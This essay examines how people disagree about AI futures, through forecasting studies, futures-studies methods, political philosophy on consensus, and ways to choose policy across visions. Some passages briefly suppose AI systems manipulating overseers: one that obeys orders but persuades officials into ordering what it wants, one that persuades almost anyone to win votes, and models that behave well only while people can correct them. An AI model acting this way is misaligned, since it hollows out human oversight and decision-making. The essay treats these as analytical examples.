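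One reason for the small effect is that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so an answer that mattered to one group might not matter to the other. Some of the most common topics in public arguments, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

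Another reason is that much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Little that happens by 2030 could show which group's date is closer.

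This was a dispute about facts, and eight weeks of work by well-informed people hardly reduced it. People may therefore be unable to settle a factual dispute before a decision is due. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The question of which comparison is better is also factual, in a sense, but no experiment will answer it soon.

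People with very different forecasts may still agree about what to do, as with the joint statement in Asterisk. One participant thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Someone who would support strict regulation at any risk above 0.1% would support it at both groups' final estimates. The two groups could be on the same side of the switch point described in the X and Y example.

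Values also affected what the question measured. The question counted extinction as a catastrophe even if humanity's AI successors flourished, so someone with Sutton's outlook could give catastrophe a high probability without being worried. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly noted that not every participant would have seen the outcome in the displacement question as bad.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the concerned and sceptical groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that they weren't simply talking past each other. But a commenter pointed out that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that many things, some of them unlikely, have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. If that was the most important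 argument, the sceptics may have understood the details better than the main point.

The institute's researchers have since published a paper on two such studies in the journal *Risk Analysis*. According to the abstract on *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, Wharton School's page about one of the researchers, neither group changed its long-term estimates. The gap again shrank for questions about the more distant future. Participants registered their cruxes in advance, so in 2030 researchers can check whether people change their minds when they said they would. It would take little effort to run an earlier check by asking the sceptics in the 2023 project about the attack on Hugging Face, since they said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them more than theory.

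Scientists who collaborate with their opponents sometimes change their minds. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. All of them had completed their projects, so the figures may overstate how often such collaborations change minds. The scholars could also run an experiment together and look at the result, which people who disagree about the year 2100 cannot do.

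### Five disagreements that evidence may not settle

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* argues that most AI debates aren't really about evidence. The institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, says evidence can't settle debates about futures nobody has seen, so people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or loyalty to a group.

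The five questions in the table are the institute's. The other columns sort out which parts of each question evidence could address.

| Question | What evidence could show | What people might still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Can language models be conscious? | Which features of conscious brains the models share | Whether those features are enough |
| Should governments regulate AI before harm occurs? | How well courts and regulators have coped with earlier technologies | How much caution an irreversible risk justifies |
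| Do AI models absorb human values as they become more capable? | How models behave as they improve | Whether they behave well only while people can still correct them |
| Can language models produce new explanations? | Whether their hypotheses survive experiments | What counts as new |
| Will AI replace workers or help them? | What happens to jobs and wages | Whether a world without paid work would be good |

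"Philosophical" is too broad a label for this list, because whether AI replaces workers is mostly an economic question. The economist Alex Imas, one of the people the institute describes, expects many white-collar jobs to survive because workers will have more time for the tasks AI can't do. He concedes that this depends on workers moving to new tasks as fast as AI automates old ones, which researchers can measure. Tamay Besiroglu founded a company to automate all human labour and thinks the resulting wealth could support everyone. A worker could accept his entire forecast and still dread that future, in which case their disagreement would be about values.

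A person can turn a factual question into one that evidence can't answer. The physicist David Deutsch argues that language models can't make the original guesses that new knowledge requires. There is evidence that AI can already propose novel hypotheses, but Deutsch could reply that these only extend existing lines of research. That might be right, but to keep the question factual, he would have to say beforehand what kind of hypothesis would count as original.

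The institute's list and the mapping post are both meant to describe what underlies disagreements about AI, but they overlap less than one might expect. The institute's list has nothing on whether moral truth exists and little on attack and defence, while the post doesn't cover whether AI can make discoveries. Both lists are probably incomplete, and neither directly addresses who has the right to choose the future, which was one of the main points at issue between Sutton and Patel.

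The Cosmos Institute also observes that answers to the five questions tend to go together. People who think a machine could be conscious are often optimistic about AI making discoveries, although neither belief implies the other. The institute attributes this to temperament, which could be right, but there may be a better explanation in this case. Someone who believes that thought is a kind of information processing has grounds for both views. A group could check by asking each person for a reason that connects their answers. Someone who can't give one may have picked up both beliefs from the same friends.

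### Causal layered analysis

Some people can't say what would change their minds, or reject the question as badly framed. Causal layered analysis, which Inayatullah introduced in 1998, is a way to look for the assumptions behind their answers. A group examines an issue at four levels:

- headline: the facts and complaints that people repeat without much question
- system: the economic, political and technical causes behind the headlines
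- worldview: the beliefs about how the world works, and ought to work, that make the system seem natural
- metaphor: the image or story that gives the worldview its emotional force

After working down through the levels, the group tries out a different worldview or metaphor and works back up. It asks what systems people would build if they thought that way, and what the headlines would then be.

Inayatullah and Ivana Milojević have applied this to AI. In the abstract of *Love, Power, and Spirit*, they describe different experiences of AI. Inayatullah has written about the rights of robots since the 1980s and sees the potential for sentience and legal personhood. Milojević long distrusted technology but found that ChatGPT freed her from the disadvantages of writing in a second language, though she still worries about groups that remain marginalised.

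These readings differ in emphasis more than they conflict, and both writers hope for a future in which humans and AI evolve together spiritually. The article also contains a sharper dispute. In her own narrative, Milojević calls ChatGPT's help with English a form of linguistic equality, perhaps even justice. Later, she and her co-author treat improving one's grammar to suit native speakers, who are often the decision makers, as merely marginal change. The four levels help show how the same fact could support both conclusions.

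| Level | "AI's help makes people more equal" | "It leaves the inequality in place" |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Writers finish in minutes what used to take days | They still have to write in English |
| System | They no longer pay copy editors | Native speakers often make the decisions, and wealth flows to those who already have it |
| Worldview | An accent shouldn't affect how people judge an idea | A fair world respects many languages and ways of knowing |
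| Metaphor | A level playing field | Catching up on the coloniser's terms |

Both headlines are true, so neither is in dispute. At the system level, researchers could find out whether journals now accept more articles by non-native speakers and whether those authors get better jobs. Suppose both gaps closed completely. A person in the left-hand column would probably be satisfied, but one in the right-hand column could object that success still depended on English. Their remaining disagreement would be about what fairness requires. Asking for a conditional preference like this at each level tests whether the people involved would change their minds, which the rest of the analysis does not do.

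The levels don't run neatly from fact to value. A belief in steady technological progress belongs to the worldview level, but it is partly a claim about history. People's values also influence which headlines they notice.

The method can also favour the people who use it. In *Love, Power, and Spirit*, Milojević and Inayatullah (2026) fill in their own table for "current reality" and "transformed reality". The current reality includes seeing AI as a neutral tool and accepting damage for the sake of progress, while in the transformed reality AI is a "partner in evolution". Aguirre prefers a future in which AI remains a tool, so the table lists something close to his preferred future among the things to overcome. When the purpose is to map a disagreement, each side should fill in its own column.

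The metaphors may be the most useful part, because people can often give one before they can give an argument. In workshops that Milojević and Inayatullah ran, participants called AI everything from a "surveillance monster" to a "guardian angel". One senior futurist felt that using AI was cheating, and later came to see it as grace, a gift he hadn't earned. Presumably he had learned nothing new about the software, and evidence about its accuracy wouldn't have addressed his original objection.

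### Where facts and values get mixed up

The conditional-preference test assumes that people form beliefs about the world and then apply their values to those beliefs. But some people start with the future they want and adopt beliefs that support it. X might like a strong central power and put the chance of an attack advantage at 0.7 because that estimate justifies having one. X would then look for faults in evidence that should lower the estimate.

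Experiments support this worry. In five experiments with more than 7,000 participants, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025; abstract in the Wharton School list) gave people research summaries that differed only in how morally welcome the conclusion was. People who were offended by the conclusion were more likely to call the summary incomprehensible and to deny that research could answer the question. Someone who says "this is really a question of values" may therefore be offering a sincere diagnosis or avoiding unwelcome evidence.

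One way to check whether people's beliefs follow their preferences is to ask for their forecasts before mentioning any vision. A stricter test would be an experiment in which researchers give half the participants an argument that an attack advantage strengthens the case for concentrated power, and the other half an argument that it strengthens the case against. If supporters of concentrated power then rated an attack advantage as more likely in the first group than in the second, their beliefs would be following their preferences. Short-term forecasts with a prize for accuracy would also help, because the prize gives people a reason to be accurate even when the answer doesn't suit them.

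Words can mix facts and values too. People who use the word "control" are describing a relationship and usually also judging it. In the Cosmos Institute's account of alignment, control is an unsolved engineering problem, so achieving it would be good. Milojević and Inayatullah mostly use the word for surveillance and domination, and ask whether people are building AI from a desire for control or from curiosity. If a poll asked both sets of authors whether humans should control AI, they would be answering different questions.

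Describing an arrangement without the word "control" helps separate disputes of fact from disputes of value. People who agree on the description and still argue about "control" are probably arguing about whether the arrangement is good. This doesn't always work, because people may need to know why control matters before they can apply the word to a new case. For example, an AI might obey every order but be so persuasive that officials always end up ordering what it suggested. Someone who values control as protection against rebellion would say the officials still have it, while someone who values it as self-government would say they have lost it.

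The ratings in the X, Y and Z example can also depend on unstated beliefs. Z may dislike concentrated power because Z expects rulers never to give it up. If so, we can ask how Z would rate it if courts could reliably remove them. Suppose Z's rating of concentrated power in a world where attack has the advantage then rose from 20 to 50, and the other ratings stayed the same. At a 0.7 chance of an attack advantage, Z would still choose distributed power, by 45 points to 38, but would now switch if that chance rose above about 0.78. Evidence could then settle what had looked like a dispute of values. A stated value may just be a belief that nobody has asked about yet, so it is worth asking this kind of question several times before concluding that argument is useless.

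Finally, experience can change people's values as well as their beliefs, and it is often hard to tell which. Milojević went from distrusting AI to being enthralled by it, and then to what she describes as negotiating the terms of a longer relationship. Her values may have changed, or she may have only learned new facts. She had cared about people at a disadvantage for decades, and she learned that this technology helped one of them, herself. If she had known that earlier, she might have approved of it then. A sceptic could reply that people get used to convenience and then find reasons to approve of it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people before they start using a technology what they want, and what they would want if it worked as promised, then ask again a few years later. If people find that it works exactly as promised and now want something different, their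 values have probably changed.

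## Whether the methods assume values that people do not share

Some people will still want different futures after considering all the evidence, because their values differ. A map should show that disagreement fairly. But the people who design and run the methods have values too, and if they build those values into the questions, participants who don't share them are at a disadvantage from the start.

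### Three places where values get in

The objection is that these methods assume values that some people may not share. A workshop that seeks "the preferred future" assumes that one exists. Calling something a "weight" treats it as an obstacle, though other people may want to keep it. And whoever chooses the participants and topics decides whose values count before the discussion begins.

A preferred future always belongs to some person or group, and calling it "the preferred future" hides whose it is. A mixed group that has to agree on one image by a deadline will usually choose a phrase that nobody minds. The review of the Futures Triangle in the Journal of Futures Studies warns of this under the heading "consensus that masks conflict". Because the triangle is so comfortable to use, participants may settle on a generic image of the future (the triangle's "pull"), such as "a sustainable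 future", and avoid discussing values and power. The reviewers consider this one cause of "foresight theatre", in which an organisation performs futures work without the substance.

One participant's sustainable future might include nuclear power and steady growth, while another's includes small farms and much less consumption. The phrase "AI that benefits humanity" would hide at least as much disagreement. Andreessen, Aguirre and Amodei could all endorse it, and so could Sutton, if he counts AI successors as humanity's offspring. A facilitator can test a phrase like this by asking each participant to name something they want that the phrase rules out, and if nobody can, the group has agreed on very little.

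The reviewers don't entirely follow their own warning. They cite participants' "surprise at the degree of alignment" as evidence that the triangle engages people. The participants may have discovered real common ground, or they may have had the illusion of agreement that the reviewers describe later. Nobody can tell which without asking the participants separately what they think they agreed to.

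The word "weight" also favours change over keeping things as they are. Inayatullah compares the triangle's forces to three in Tantric philosophy, matching the vision to the pure, the push to the changing, and the weight to the crude and restricted. He lists "lighten the weights" among the strategies a group might adopt. When the museum he advised considered crowdsourcing its exhibits, the scenario in which experts kept curating them was the "disowned" one. Patel and Lim (2026) go further, presenting the triangle and their reversed version as ways to diagnose why organisations move "imaginatively forward" or stay "strategically stuck". Those two categories leave out organisations that are already where they want to be.

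A defender can reply that "weight" only describes how something relates to a particular future. A constitution that bans torture is a weight on every future that includes torture, and most people would want that weight to be as heavy as possible. This is a good defense of the definition, but the bias comes in when the group turns to strategy, because the usual aim is then to reach the future at the top of the page. One test for this bias is whether a workshop's participants could decide that the weight is worth more than the vision, and give up the vision. The museum's staff partly gave up their vision when they kept some expert curation.

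The choice of topic can also exclude people. Someone who wants no AGI at all has nothing to say in a workshop on how to prepare for it. Even the futures cone can limit which futures people can prefer. An article from the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) points out that Hancock and Bezold's 1994 version places preferable futures inside the possible ones, so a group can only prefer what somebody has judged possible. Voros avoids this by letting people prefer futures that others consider preposterous.

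The choice of participants matters at least as much. In *A speculative co-production of the future?*, Chambers asks researchers who produce knowledge with the public, "Co-producing what, by whom, for whom?" Choosing people by lot removes the organiser's favouritism but can still leave groups out. If one person in ten holds a certain view, the chance that a random group of 12 includes none of them is 0.9¹², or 28%. For a group of 40, the chance is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. RAND's workshop on 2045 had only 12 participants, who weren't chosen by lot, so it was probably more likely to miss a minority than a random group of 12.

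Organisers can stop asking for a single future and let participants defend a weight, but somebody always has to decide whom to invite and what to ask. At most, organisers can publish these choices so that people who would have chosen differently can run their own workshop and compare the results.

### Separate triangles still need a common description

Drawing a separate triangle for each group's future addresses the objection that the method assumes a common goal. Supporters of a green city and supporters of a picket-fence suburb don't have to want any of the same things. The Journal of Futures Studies review recommends this approach when views diverge, and describes the triangle's corners as interpretations that participants produce together rather than objective facts.

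Even so, the groups' triangles can be compared only if the groups describe the forces in roughly the same terms. They need to accept that the past, present and future are separate sources of force, and that a number is the right evidence for a push, which not everyone does. The review mentions the Māori concept of walking backwards into the future, in which people face the past and take their bearings from it. For someone who thinks this way, a corner where the past mostly holds people back is misleading. The announcement of ŌFC's workshop in Aotearoa New Zealand, *Reimagining the Futures Triangle*, asks whether some of the language needs redefining, what an indigenous perspective would look like, and whether the model should be a triangle at all.

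People can also disagree about what an item in a corner of the triangle is. Milojević's *Contextualising conflict* applies the triangle to a dispute over a pedestrian signal with a female figure, installed at a Melbourne intersection in March 2017. Newspapers, informal surveys and social media showed many different views, often strongly held. Suppose one resident thinks the old signal showed a man and told women that the street wasn't designed for them, while another thinks it showed a person and meant only "walk". The first would enter the old signal as a weight on equality. The second wouldn't enter it in any corner, because as she describes it, the signal has no bearing on equality.

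This problem is much larger for AI. Most people would describe the growing number of AI agents as the spread of a tool, and record it as a push towards automation. Someone who believes that the agents have experiences could describe the same growth as a population explosion among beings with no rights. The two could draw separate triangles and agree on the number of agents, but the diagrams would not show why one of them was horrified.

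I don't think—

the words that begin many objections in a workshop—can mean that a person doubts a force exists, or that they would describe it differently. A facilitator should ask which. People don't need identical descriptions to map a disagreement, but each has to be able to pick out what the other is talking about. A short note beside each entry, in its supporter's own words, is often enough for that.

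A group can also rename the triangle's corners or abandon the triangle. This is fairer to people whose view of time or history doesn't fit it, but it makes the results harder to compare. For instance, if each group invents its own categories, two coders can't check whether they sort the factors alike.

### The past as a store of shared values

Leong and Weber's Co-Creative Futures Triangle directly addresses the complaint about weights by treating the past as a store of shared values. According to the Journal of Futures Studies review, it also aims to build consensus. The reviewers found that participants in other cases also often used history to recover forgotten stories or remind themselves who they were, and the reviewers came to see the past as a "living reservoir of values" as well as a burden.

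This method treats tradition more favorably than the original triangle does, but it requires more agreement. In the original, people can list one another's history even if they dislike it, but here they need to have values in common, or at least believe they do. The method therefore suits groups whose members joined for a common purpose. Members of a nurses' union deciding how to use AI, for example, might disagree about software but share a long history of putting patients first.

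Humanity has no such history to consult about AI. Many people remember the Industrial Revolution as the escape from poverty, while others remember it for the loss of land and trades, or for the empires it helped to build. A facilitator who asks a mixed group what "we" should carry forward will probably hear words like "dignity" and "freedom". Those words may reflect real common ground, but a supporter of Tool AI could say "freedom" and mean human freedom, while a supporter of AI successors could mean freedom for all minds.

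One could test the agreement by asking participants privately, before and after the workshop, what the shared value requires in some hard cases, such as whether a community may forbid its members to use AI, or whether someone may create a mind that enjoys serving them. If their answers differ as much afterwards as they did before, they have gained little more than a common vocabulary from the workshop.

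### Agreeing on a procedure instead

People who can't share a goal might still agree on how to live together or how to make decisions. The philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein each gave a well-known account of such agreement.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks how a society can be just and stable when its citizens hold religious and philosophical views that will never be reconciled. His answer is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own differing views. Religious believers might support freedom of conscience because they think faith counts only if freely chosen. Followers of Kant or Mill might support it because they think people should direct their own lives.

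Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce, which he calls a modus vivendi. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might tolerate each other while neither could win, but each would stop if it became strong enough to impose its faith. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principles even if they gained power. The distinction matters for AI because the balance of power could shift very quickly. An AI company that accepts limits only because its rivals are close behind has agreed to a truce, and might drop those limits if it pulled far enough ahead.

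For Rawls, an overlapping consensus is agreement on a moral conception of justice and of citizens as free and equal. He uses a separate term, constitutional consensus, for a shallower agreement on democratic procedures and some basic rights. He expects an overlapping consensus only among "reasonable" views, whose holders are willing to propose fair terms and to accept that sensible people will go on disagreeing. This definition excludes anyone who thinks that the right values should spread with or without consent.

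In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observes that people who disagree about general principles can often agree on a particular result. Several people may want to protect an endangered species, one because nature matters in itself, another because the ecosystem depends on the species, and a third because it might yield a medicine. They can pass a law protecting it without deciding who is right. Sunstein suggests looking for agreement on particular cases, which asks less of people than the more abstract agreement Rawls looks for.

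He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. They may all favour free speech and then argue about every difficult case. Agreement on "a sustainable future" is of this kind. It gives people a common starting point, but an organiser who reports it as agreement about what to do has misread it.

Sunstein's approach is better suited to mapping a disagreement, because it requires people to agree on a narrow question and lets them record separate reasons. Its weakness is that it was made for judges and legislators, who can revisit a question later. A decision that permanently rules out other futures may force people to face the principles they had agreed to set aside.

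The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that procedures can be neutral. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that they already involve substantial ethical commitments, and that people can follow a rule together only if they share practices that give it meaning. She also argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that presenting the terms of debate as simply rational hides this exclusion and makes it harder to challenge.

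Voting is an example of how this could matter for AI. If one AI in a town of 1,000 humans made 1,000 copies of itself, the town would have 1,001 AIs. Under "one human, one vote", the AIs could not vote. Under "one mind, one vote", they would win every vote in which they all agreed. Both rules are easy to apply, but choosing between them requires a position on whether AIs count, which is one of the things the town disagrees about. Under a third rule, such as one vote for each original and none for copies, people would instead disagree about what makes something a copy.

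Mouffe wants people in a democracy to treat opponents as adversaries with a right to fight for their views, not as enemies to destroy. But she expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they dispute what those words mean. So she too needs some agreement, and a person who rejects equality among humans, or between humans and AIs, could object to her terms just as she objects to Rawls's.

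Her argument is strongest against organisers who present a result as one everybody would accept. It is weaker against a map that records the terms of the discussion and who rejected them. For example, a citizens' assembly could publish a minority report on its rules alongside the one on its recommendations.

### The rule against permanent rules

Even liberal pluralists, who don't want anybody's values to win, would impose a value on people who reject it. Their rule is that nobody may impose values, and they would enforce it against people who think correct values should spread whether or not others consent.

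Enforcing the rule adds to the difficulty. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that if people are to have a right to leave any community, some higher authority must be able to overrule the community, and nobody can have a right to leave that authority. Liberal states already work this way. A citizen may leave a church but can't opt out of the courts' authority. After AGI, the higher authority might have to control beings that differ enormously in power. It would also have to regulate which minds anyone may create, to stop people from creating minds that could never want to leave.

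The authority would have to decide where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins. People already argue about this in religious education and family life. Suppose a community raises its children to believe that leaving is a terrible sin. Intervening would overrule the community's values, but a pluralist who does nothing may be abandoning the children. Protecting the right to leave doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what that right requires.

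Keeping the future open also seems to require a small amount of lock-in. It means preventing anyone from closing it, perhaps forever, and a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. The post raises the same worry about waypoint futures, since the institutions that keep options open could become hard to remove.

The author's partial answer is that the rule can be entrenched without being permanent, just as constitutions are hard but not impossible to amend. A rule could say, without contradiction, that no rule is permanent, including itself, and that changing it requires broad agreement.

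This reply is limited because a rule that can formally be revised may still be permanent in practice. Suppose a future society has 100 communities and 75 must agree to any amendment, so any 26 can block one. In human societies, a blocking minority seldom lasts for centuries, partly because people die and their grandchildren think differently. But if AIs with fixed values ran 26 of the communities, they could block an amendment for as long as they existed. The rule could also become too easy to change. If an AI could persuade almost anybody of almost anything, it could quickly win 75 votes, and the threshold would offer no protection. The author similarly suspects that the difference between "hard to change" and "locked in" would shrink after AGI.

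The author also replies that if people have to lock in something, they should choose the framework that leaves the most options open within it. Waiting too long wastes time, but spreading the wrong values across the universe may be impossible to undo. This is a good argument for anyone who is unsure which values are right, but it will not persuade someone who is certain. It also treats a mistake as recoverable if society can later correct it, even though correcting it would not undo the harm to people or animals who suffer in the meantime.

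The philosopher William MacAskill faces the same problem with viatopia, the waypoint future he favours. In *Better Futures* (2025), he says that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake, yet he thinks viatopia would plausibly include thoughtful decisions, very low existential risk and room for many moral views. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how people should live has no reason to want many moral views to flourish, and might see a long period of reflection as disobedience.

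The regress shows that no framework is neutral between all values, but frameworks still differ in how much they impose. One that stops people from conquering their neighbours leaves more ways of life available than one that dictates how everyone prays. It makes sense for a map to list a pluralist framework as a vision with supporters and opponents, instead of treating it as a neutral basis for comparing the other visions.

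### Would people agree if they thought for long enough?

If careful thinking would eventually lead people to the same values, a method that assumes shared values may only be premature. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether it would. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The essay is sceptical, but it reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts were optimistic. These optimists think even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because under the right conditions he would work out what is valuable and come to want it. Forethought breaks this into three claims: most people with power would converge on the same view, that view would be accurate, and they would be motivated to act on it.

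Optimists can start from existing agreement. People with very different worldviews want health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their moral disagreements rest on factual disputes that AI could help settle.

Forethought replies that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while ultimately wanting different things. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might create a state of endless bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider close to worthless.

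Some present agreement may also come from pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, but the change didn't start with careful moral reflection. The same could happen on a small scale in a workshop, where agreeing with the group is easier than prolonging the discussion.

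Optimists also point to moral progress, such as the end of legal slavery and the spread of democratic values. But people today learned their values from the history they are judging, so unsurprisingly they approve of where it led. Forethought adds that if China had industrialised first, or if Germany had won the Second World War, the world might have converged on different values. Groups that won their rights also often did so by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds never to want to.

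#### Whether reflection pulls people together

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so the similarity of their moral views today is weak evidence of where those views would end up.

How far apart they end up depends on whether anything draws them to the same place. Suppose two people start with the same view, and at each step of reflection each of them moves one unit up or down a line at random. After *n* steps, the typical gap between them is √(2*n*), which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that good arguments also pull each person a tenth of the way back to a common point before every step. The typical gap then settles at about 3.2 units, however long they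 walk:

√(2 / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 3.2.

If two people are each pulled back toward a different point, the gap between them settles at roughly the distance between those points, provided the points are far apart. A random walk can't show that people will diverge, because it leaves out the pull that optimists about convergence believe in. Anyone arguing against convergence has to explain why there would be no common pull, or why people wouldn't follow it.

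Forethought explains why people might not converge on the same moral views, whether or not moral truth exists. If it exists, it could draw people toward the same views, but it might seem so strange that they wouldn't act on it. They might even avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If there is no moral truth, each person can still ask what they would want after ideal reflection, but they also have to decide what counts as ideal. One person might trust intuitions and another might prefer simple theories, so they need not reach the same conclusions.

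The remaining differences could be large even between people who seem to agree. Two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them. If there were 20 such questions, and they had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they would agree on all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real answers are probably not independent, because one theory may settle several questions at once, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly small differences add up.

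People may also ignore the conclusions they would reach through reflection. In Forethought's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. If an AI told them what they would think after a million years, its advice might seem alien to them.

#### How much disagreement to expect

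An appendix to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives different reasons to expect lasting disagreement. The author doubts that anyone can solve the problem of values, because there are too many possible values, they keep changing, and they depend too much on what other people value for even a superintelligence to model them all.

A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expects future humans to differ greatly from us because they will modify themselves and their descendants, and because evolutionary pressure will favor some beliefs over others. The commenter concludes that we should expect the future to be neutral in value. But people who are very different from us could still be very similar to one another. Evolutionary pressure could remove disagreement by leaving only the values that spread best, though this is not the kind of convergence that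 optimists hope for.

Forethought's case against full convergence is persuasive, but it concerns an unusually demanding standard. Forethought thinks only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small differences in values could lead to a much worse future. People who want to share a planet peacefully can tolerate much larger differences. A weaker convergence, on such things as not torturing anyone, might be likely even if Forethought is right about everything else.

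A map of disagreement can't rely on agreement that people might reach after a million years of thought, because decisions about AI may come within a few decades. It's safer to map the values people have now and ask them separately which ones they would be willing to revise.

### What each method needs people to share

The methods differ a good deal in how much agreement they require.

| Method | What people must share | Why |
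|---|---|---|
| Collecting visions | Only willingness to take part | Each vision can stand in its supporter's own words |
| Polls | A description | Answers are comparable only if people read the question alike |
| Citizens' assembly | A procedure | Members must accept how the group hears evidence and decides |
| One Futures Triangle for a whole group | A goal | Every force is placed in relation to one future |
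| Separate triangles | A description | Readers must be able to tell which forces the groups dispute |
| Co-Creative Futures Triangle | A goal, and values from a common past | The group uses those values to design its future |
| Exploratory scenarios | A description | The group has to agree on the factors and their possible states |
| Backcasting from one future | A goal, or willingness to imagine having it | The steps lead back from a single endpoint |
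| Conditional-preference test | A description | Both sides must mean the same thing by the fact they suppose settled |
| Causal layered analysis, with a column for each side | Only willingness to take part | Each side describes its own worldview and metaphor |

An organiser who doubts that people share a goal should therefore not start with a single triangle or the co-creative version. It is safer to collect visions and let each side fill in its own causal layered analysis, and the results may show whether the sides' descriptions overlap enough to use separate triangles. Backcasting is more flexible than it looks, because people can do it without sharing a goal. RAND's participants had no shared goal, but most could pretend for a day that they lived in a future somebody else had chosen.

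Willingness to take part is a small requirement, but some people won't meet it. A group that opposes AGI altogether may think helping to plan for it would make it look legitimate, and a religious community may not accept that its way of life is one option among many. Their refusal is also a position on the future, so the map should include it, along with any reasons they give.

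## Choosing what to do when values still differ

People who still want different futures after comparing forecasts and values can look for actions they all support, make a deal, or put off the decision. Each option works for only some disagreements.

### Actions that several visions support

Suppose four people with different visions of the future have to choose a policy together. One is a liberal pluralist, one wants a waypoint future, one wants AI to extrapolate people's preferences, and one hopes for a bargain with AI successors. Each of them scores three actions. The scores are invented and range from −2 to +2, with doing nothing at 0.

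| Action | Liberal pluralist | Waypoint | Preference extrapolation | Bargain with AI successors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools for negotiation and verification | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| Put frontier development under central control | −2 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Release model weights openly | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The tools have the highest total, and central control scores slightly better than doing nothing. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Suppose the pluralist had used a scale from −6 to +6 and tripled each score. The totals would be +7 for the tools, −3 for central control and +2 for open release. Open release would then beat doing nothing and central control wouldn't, although nobody had changed their mind. If the pluralist's scores were more than eight times as large as in the table, open release would overtake the tools.

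There may be no right scale for adding up gains across different moral views. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) doubts that any sensible method exists, and points out that many moral theories are incompatible with measuring such gains at all.

The group could instead ask whether an action would leave anyone worse off than doing nothing. This test uses only whether each person's score is positive or negative, which doesn't change if someone stretches their scale. The tools pass. Central control fails because the pluralist would be worse off, and open release fails because the other three would be.

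However, this test favors whatever arrangement is already in place. Suppose developers already release their weights openly and will continue unless the four people agree to stop them. Ending the releases would change the scores by −2, +1, +2 and +1. Three people would gain, but the change fails the test because the pluralist would lose. If developers currently keep their weights private, open release fails the same test. The outcome depends on the starting arrangement, even though the four people want the same things in both cases.

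It's also hard to say what "doing nothing" means for AI, because companies would keep developing it. MIRI expects disaster if nobody intervenes, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. Supporters of each view could score the same action +1 while comparing it with very different worlds. Before anyone scores an action, the group should write down what it expects to happen without an agreement.

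#### Do coordination tools really help every vision?

The tools pass the test in this example because of the invented numbers. The main support for the real claim is an argument in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, which takes the visions one at a time. Liberal pluralists need ways to manage relations between communities. Cooperation based on abundance needs easy bargaining and reliable information. People in a waypoint future need better ways to reason about what to do next. Humanity would also want good negotiating tools while it still had some leverage over its AI successors.

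The argument includes no separate reason for preference extrapolation. The decentralised version depends on bargaining, so a reason would be easy to supply for it, but someone who trusts a single system to work out what humanity wants may have much less use for negotiation. The claim is plausible but untested, since nobody appears to have asked the supporters of each vision. The pacing letter supports it slightly, because people with different aims jointly asked for tools of roughly this kind.

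The same tools could also help somebody dominate everyone else. A system for inspecting data centres could let one government watch all its rivals' projects. Better ways to make agreements would help conspirators trust each other, just as they would help honest governments. An AI that negotiates on a person's behalf might also gradually change what that person wants.

Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", which would remove the need for trust. But this carries a further risk, because people could presumably use the same tools to bind themselves to carry out threats.

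It makes more sense, then, to score a tool together with who controls it. The pluralist might give +1 to a system that inspectors from many countries run jointly, and −2 to the same system if one government owned it.

### Trading across moral views

When an action fails because one person would lose, the others can try to compensate that person. If developers already release their weights, ending the releases and building the tools together would still lower the pluralist's score, but only by one point, and would raise the others' scores by 3, 3 and 2, assuming the scores simply add up. The other three might make up the pluralist's lost point by guaranteeing small developers access to the most advanced models.

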